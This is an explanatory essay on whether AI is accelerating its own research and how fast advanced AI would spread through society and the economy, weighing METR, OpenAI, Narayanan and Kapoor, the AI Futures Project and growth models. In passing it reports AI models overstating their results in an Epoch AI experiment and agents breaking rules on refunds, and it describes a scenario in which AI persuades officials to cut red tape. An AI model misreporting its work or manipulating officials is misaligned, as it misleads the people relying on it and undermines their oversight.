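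Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

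Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also measures well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread open since 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the same kind of index in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist questions whether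 they explain Anthropic's. Each company's progress sped up once, as it would if Anthropic had mastered a new training method a year after OpenAI.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found some support for this in April 2026. Progress on three of its four measures of capability had accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because recent training had not focused on that kind of work.

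METR allows for part of this explanation, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the speed-up in late 2026. But that figure is a guess based partly on redacted evidence, and nostalgebraist's account fits the public data at least as well. The two accounts' predictions should diverge during 2027, because a one-off gain from reasoning would leave Anthropic's models improving at a steady, faster rate, while a feedback loop would make the rate keep rising.

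### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from *pretraining* and that companies should use pretraining as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast amount of text.

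The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model gave "chocolate". If the probability is 0.5, the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If a better model gives 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The tester then averages the loss over every word in the test.

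OpenAI released this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which it had tested on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability a typical model gave to the correct next fragment rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

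AI-assisted research is one possible cause, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then quickly trained several larger models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

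A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss hardly changed.

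The loss data are therefore good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, but they do little to show that AI caused the improvement so far. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should end when the backlog runs out.

The size of any speedup also depends on whether progress comes from better methods or better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the methods and public datasets available each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help filter and write training data, so the loop could include this work. But a company that pays doctors and engineers to write examples can't get those examples faster just by running more agents.

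### How much of the research AI can do

The calculation behind the loop assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Progress would then depend on the human part, because software could no longer supply all the labor for its own improvement.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested one of the harder parts of AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of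 whether AI can invent such methods.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. METR's work at Anthropic also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers there described "signs of life".

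So in late 2026 AI does much of the labour in AI research but comes up with few of the best ideas. This can still produce a real speed-up, since people with good ideas can test many more of them. But it isn't yet the closed loop Good described. It's unclear how long AI will lag in producing ideas, because the models that failed Epoch AI's test were already behind the best ones when Epoch AI reported the results.

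### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the gap to close very soon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

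In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, and he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

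They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research as capability scores rise | July or December 2027 |
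| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. This is because, under the two-input formula, raising output by a factor of 1.7 with compute unchanged would require about 5.7 times as much research labour.

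The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either could affect several methods at once. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from reasoning training, the 1.7 is too high and the 2027 dates lose much of their support. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast also gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group has not settled on why the forecast missed. When it required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May as well, the forecast date moved later.

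Even so, the group did expect a feedback loop of this general kind, and it moved its predicted dates earlier in response to new measurements. Its forecasts make the arrival of very capable AI within the next decade harder to dismiss, but they are a poor basis for confidence in a particular year.

### Self-improvement without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that automated AI research would have the consequences people expect. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he separated four achievements that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others, and that while one name for all four is adequate when they are far off, people need to specify which one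 they mean as AI gets closer to them.

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. A company might have a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor, test them automatically and keep those that work. Programs have done simpler versions of this for years. Or a company might use AI to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose work improves AI. Narayanan expects something nearer to the first in the short term, because AI is much better at tasks whose results it can check. Checking whether a program is faster or more efficient is easy, but nobody has a good test for creativity.

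Narayanan also thought that language models were nowhere close to having the flashes of insight in which scientists connect unrelated fields. He suggested that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, and may return the next morning with a better one, but that current models can't do this. He presented these ideas as hypotheses and acknowledged that AI had produced a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

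The exceptions became much larger that autumn. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned two standard assumptions about how fast any computer could solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

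These results are strong evidence against the view that AI lacks creativity. Generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is unlikely to be a routine recombination of known methods. But a narrower version of Narayanan's argument still holds. Mathematics is especially well suited to a system that learns from checkable results, because a computer can verify a complete proof line by line. Success there doesn't show that AI can choose a good research programme when nobody will know for years whether the choice was right.

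AI research lies between these cases. A new training method is easy to check because it either lowers the loss or doesn't, but each test uses compute. Epoch AI's models had a measurable goal and still fell far short, which suggests that ease of checking is not enough when each attempt takes a lot of compute. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs like the one in mathematics could reach pretraining as early as 2027. If it does, the creativity argument will have little support, and the shortage of compute will be the main reason to expect a slower loop.

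A mathematical breakthrough can also be profound in theory but too small to matter in practice. One problem in Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Their method reduces the running time from about n² steps to n^1.9992, where n is the length of the list. For a trillion numbers, the new exponent would save about 2% of the work, before counting the method's extra overheads, and the discovery won't speed up the training of the next model.

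In an earlier exchange, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that AI research tends to crowd around popular ideas, and that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement began. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agreed that the change would be gradual but argued that it could still be fast. It compared the change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The arithmetic of the loop supports this reply, since at r = 2 software improves smoothly and still becomes a thousand times better in just over three years.

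Narayanan's other argument applies however capable AI becomes in the laboratory. Testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and better software can't shorten a five-year survival study to one year. Some tasks also have limits that no intelligence can remove. Weather, for example, is too chaotic to forecast precisely a year ahead. Narayanan thinks that in many other tasks, people's tools and knowledge limit them more than their brains do, so people working with AI could keep pace with AI working alone.

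The point about clinical trials is hard to dispute, but the one about people keeping pace is much weaker. A chess master adds little to a modern chess program, and a person who takes an hour to understand each decision will slow down a system that makes thousands a minute. Clinical trials and weather limit what a superintelligence could achieve quickly in medicine or forecasting, but they would limit it much less in programming, persuasion or finance, where it could test an idea in minutes.

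## Would society take decades to absorb advanced AI?

A system that can test an idea in minutes changes very little until people put it to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

### Four stages from the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan's keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, set the argument out as a causal model with four stages. Software is the example:

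1. *Capabilities.* Models get better at writing code.
2. *Products.* Companies build coding agents, which turn that ability into something a programmer can use.
3. *Early adoption.* Programmers try the agents and learn which ways of working produce dependable software.
4. *Adaptation.* Firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology.

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades, and said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software. Nobody knows what adaptation will look like. If agents could write ten-million-line programs that weren't full of bugs, each team could have its own custom software, and the world might no longer need software companies.

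The model implies that faster AI research shortens only the first stage, the development of capabilities. Suppose capabilities take 5 years, products 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 25, for a total of 38 years. If the capabilities arrived overnight, the process would still take 33 years. These numbers are invented, and in practice the stages overlap, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI research goes. The argument would fail if AI could also shorten the later stages by building the products and redesigning the firms.

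### The electric factory

A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed.

*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* traces how electricity replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. Owners first used a large electric motor to turn the old shafts, then gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity saved some energy, but its more important effect was to let factories produce more with the same labour and equipment.

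That gain depended on the layout. Once machines no longer had to stand beside a shaft, owners could arrange them in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station.

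Slow reorganisation explains only part of that delay, because for nearly two decades after Edison's power station, factories had few electric motors to reorganise around. These motors supplied only 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929 (Atack and Bateman, *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*). AI should skip most of this wait for equipment, since anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day it comes out. People could still take a long time to work out what to do differently.

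Narayanan compares companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers with the factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. That seems right for the agents of 2026. The comparison gets weaker as AI improves, because an AI that could do a production engineer's job could also draw up plans for a new factory, which a motor could not do.

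### Where mistakes are expensive

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about AI itself comes from uses where errors do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

One reason for the caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

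Learning from experience is also slower when the experience is dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because developers could not let cars crash as freely as AlphaZero could lose games.

The essay argued that, outside dangerous work, headline adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That survey is more than two years old and predates coding agents that could do much useful work. The evidence about prediction tools is even more dated, because it concerns single-purpose systems that an institution has to buy and install.

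### How reliable the agents are

In a newer study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had become more dependable as they became more capable. Most tests give the same 70% score to an agent that succeeds every time on 70% of tasks and to one that fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second is much less useful.

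The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

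They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, and made 20% of the agent's calls to outside tools hit a fault. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. This gave them twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, actions and costs | For outcomes, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
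| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

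An agent that succeeds in all five runs gets an outcome consistency of 1, one that succeeds in four gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

Narayanan said in the keynote that accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when a user phrased the request differently. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules, though they still made mistakes with charges and refunds.

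Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Its pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.5 and the GAIA benchmark allow a comparison between an early model and a late one:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GAIA | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Reliability on GAIA | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on τ-bench | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Reliability on τ-bench | 0.70 | 0.89 |

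Reliability did improve more slowly, but the gap is smaller than "five or ten points" suggests. On τ-bench, reliability rose 19 points from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. It also started much closer to its maximum, so it had less room to rise. GPT-5.5's failure rate on τ-bench is about a quarter of Claude 3 Haiku's, and its reliability falls short of perfect by a little over a third as much.

The consistency measure also inflates the scores of weak models, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for consistency of outcomes and GPT-5.5 only 0.60, although people would rather rely on GPT-5.5. The lack of measured progress is therefore partly a result of models going from failing nearly always to succeeding most of the time.

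The finding that agents are undependable still stands. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable errors stopped mattering. Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of going right, and errors are independent, the whole job has about a 61% chance of going right. At 99.9% per step, it has about a 95% chance.

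According to the same account, reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The models in the study are already behind the best ones of December 2026, and each benchmark used a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. A better scaffold can matter a great deal. Princeton University's *Insights* shows that Kapoor declared CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, solved in December 2025, after someone outside the team pointed to an updated scaffold for a model the team had already tested.

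Unreliable agents can spread quickly where a person checks their work, which is how coding assistants became popular. Narayanan's rule is that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings, and run without supervision all at once, but it can have any two of these properties.

### Why the boldest users might set the pace

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious organisations, but that the most aggressive ones would determine how fast AI spread. Its example was Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

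The reply also argued that people start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can get a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into a chatbot. The reply cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

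These figures are good evidence that early adoption is fast, but much weaker evidence about how fast organizations adapt. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has the same beds, staff and waiting list. Many people can use AI at a hospital that has changed very little, and most of the productivity gain from electricity came after people changed the factory.

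The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that adoption across most of the economy may not matter, because the important adopters in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armies. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If they set off an intelligence explosion, the resulting AI could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The reply cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

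Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. They predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, so it could not get past every regulator by persuasion alone. They also point out that taking bigger risks often fails in business. Uber and Cruise took more risks with self-driving cars than Waymo did. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo became the leader.

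But Cruise lost its licence because regulators could see what its cars did on public roads, and they see much less of what an AI company does with a model internally. *AI as Normal Technology* also explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it doesn't answer its critics on armies, one of the three groups they consider most important. An army that feared losing a war might well accept error rates that no hospital would accept.

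The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that learning from the real world must be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently those systems learned. Although teenagers already have years of experience seeing and moving around, the example shows that AI could become much faster at learning a job. Regulators might still need a long time to trust it. The AI Futures Project also accepts that factories and robots will present more barriers than office work.

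### Attackers don't have to wait

Kapoor and Narayanan have themselves narrowed the conclusions they draw from slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly, but still thought its dangers were abnormal. In reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separated the two questions. Jobs change slowly because firms have to buy products, change how they work and deal with regulation, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

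They argue that the risk of deliberate harm depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to strengthen the defenders, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay attackers only briefly. They cite software that searches automatically for security flaws. It has outperformed people for years and is free to download, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control some of these.

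This is a sensible programme, but slow diffusion makes it harder to carry out. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, while a hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier and test each repair before it can defend itself with the same model. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at real risk. If institutions do take decades to absorb AI, these places could remain vulnerable to attack for a long time.

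### What both camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for an important near-term disagreement and did not find one. The joint essay by Kapoor and colleagues, published that November, grew out of that result.

They agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, people whose tasks are taken over by AI can usually move to other tasks, and whatever AI still can't do limits the overall speed of change. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within a decade, the result would not be normal, because strong AGI would learn new tasks better than the people it displaced, leaving them no other tasks to move to.

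The essay also made predictions, and some of them have dated quickly.

Both camps thought AI might match the best people on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. This is happening early. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

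Nobody in either camp would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. It is too early to check this, but agents still fail at a lot of real work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests them on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading agent, which runs on Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Its average score is 77.4%, which suggests that it often does most of a job but gets part of it wrong.

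*New science.* They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. If mathematics counts as science, the AI proofs of autumn 2026 contradicted this prediction more than two years before that date. It may still hold for sciences that need laboratories.

Both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, the three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the two camps probably no longer agree on this.

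*Daily life.* They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, and so far it does.

AI has beaten expectations in the laboratory and on tests, while the world outside has changed about as slowly as both camps expected. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count this slow change as support for their model, but it doesn't count against the AI Futures Project, because the *AI 2027* team made the same predictions about the years before strong AGI. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies.

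### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the dispute is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, and especially about how anyone could build it. *AI 2027* argues that a company can build it inside its own laboratory by automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take a long process in which AI learns from real-world use in one industry after another. They see diffusion as part of how strong AGI gets built, so slow adoption would delay it. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

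This also explains an apparent contradiction. In 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, and later that year they agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. These statements can both be true if better methods alone never produce strong AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 make that assumption harder to believe, although proving theorems requires far less contact with the world than medicine or management does.

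The two camps disagree much less about what would follow strong AGI, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict a period they consider too far off to foresee. Their work gives good reasons to expect familiar institutions to last while AI has important weaknesses. But someone who already expects strong AGI by 2030 would need separate reasons to think that courts, factories and voters could slow down a system that is better than people at nearly everything.

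Even without strong AGI, the two sides disagree about the laboratories, armies and criminals that can use a weaker system without waiting for anyone else. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument here, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede it in the case of attackers.

Even slow diffusion could happen within one working life. Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work within a couple of decades, so someone who is 25 now would live through the change by the middle of their career.

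## What advanced AI would do to growth and work

Economists disagree widely about how much richer that reorganised economy would be. In one well-known calculation, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. In other models, output grows by 30% a year or more. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. At 30% a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years and be about 30 times as large after 13 years.

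The low figure comes from treating AI as a way to make some tasks cheaper, and the high one from treating it as a workforce that businesses can buy more of.

### AI as a way to cut costs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the gain over ten years with a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 20%, productivity across the whole economy rises by 0.2%.

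Acemoglu first circulated the calculation in 2024. He started from research suggesting that language models could greatly speed up tasks that make up about 20% of the economy. He assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within a decade, which comes to 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments had found that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Wages are a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so total costs would fall by 14.4%. Then

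0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07% a year.

All three inputs are now out of date. The 20% figure came from ratings of GPT-4, which could draft a document but could not work through a long job by itself. The 23% came from a study of image-recognition systems, when AI cost far more to run. The 27% came from people using chatbots for writing and customer service, whereas a coding agent can now take over a whole task. Nobody has agreed on replacements. If AI affected 40% of the economy and cut costs there by 30%, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or 1.1% a year. That is 18 times Acemoglu's figure and people would certainly notice it, but it is far below explosive growth.

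Other economists had already made higher estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one team that expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth and another that expected 0.5 to 1.3.

The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever numbers go into it. Neither factor can exceed 100%, so it gives at most a doubling over ten years, or about 7% growth a year, and economists derived it for much smaller changes. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes from the start that AI will not transform the economy.

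Acemoglu's paper also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, argues that research is the most important way AI could affect growth, and that even a mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth. That was a guess when Acemoglu's paper appeared. After the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, leaving research out is much harder to defend, although a proof adds nothing to output until someone finds a use for it.

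### AI as a workforce

The explosive model is based on growth over the very long run. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson pointed out that the world economy had grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which better ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. When richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people, so the loop broke and growth stopped accelerating.

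AI could close the loop again, because a company can spend its revenue on chips and electricity that do the work of people. A standard equation for output shows why this matters:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 23%, so investment pays less and less. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the country can double L as well, and output doubles. It then has twice as much to invest, which is enough to double everything again in the same time.

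If some of the money also goes into research, A rises too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used an estimate that doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling machines, workers and research together then multiplies output by about 2.5, and each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. Growth accelerates as long as

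β + 0.32 > 1

where β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers both increase by 1%. If doubling them doubles output, β is 1, so the condition holds with plenty to spare.

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked whether growth could explode without any new technology. In their model, it exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does and on the price of chips at the time. At that cost a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country.

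This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Some estimates put the brain's computation ten times higher, in which case society would have to save everything it produced. The $15,000 also excludes robots, and adding a $100,000 industrial robot for every AI worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%. However, many jobs don't need a robot, and the price of computation was halving every two and a half years. The calculation still shows that explosive growth needs AI workers to be cheap as well as capable.

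### Tasks that stay human

The oldest objection is that an economy can grow only as fast as the tasks it can't automate. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this by extending the kind of bottleneck formula used for AI research, where scarce chips limit what extra researchers can do, to all the tasks in an economy. With the same elasticity of 0.5, and with AI doing its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of

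1 / f²

where f is the share of tasks left to people. If f is 0.1, everyone who used to work on the other 90% moves to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The abundance of everything else multiplies output by another ten, and the total gain is 100-fold.

How fast growth would be depends on how long the change takes. The rates below come on top of normal growth.

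| Tasks left to people | Total gain in output | Extra growth a year if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8-fold | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 4-fold | 15% | 5% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 32% | 10% |
| 10% | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |

Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth, but it would require people to hand over most tasks to AI within about a decade. If adaptation takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the same technology would produce growth at rates that several Asian countries have already reached.

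The table makes two generous assumptions, that a redundant accountant can become a nurse and that there are enough chips for AI to do its tasks in enormous quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that even full automation would raise output only tenfold if AI never did more than nine times as much of each task as people had done. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, about 3% of the global workforce. The world has many more chips now, but still far fewer than the table assumes.

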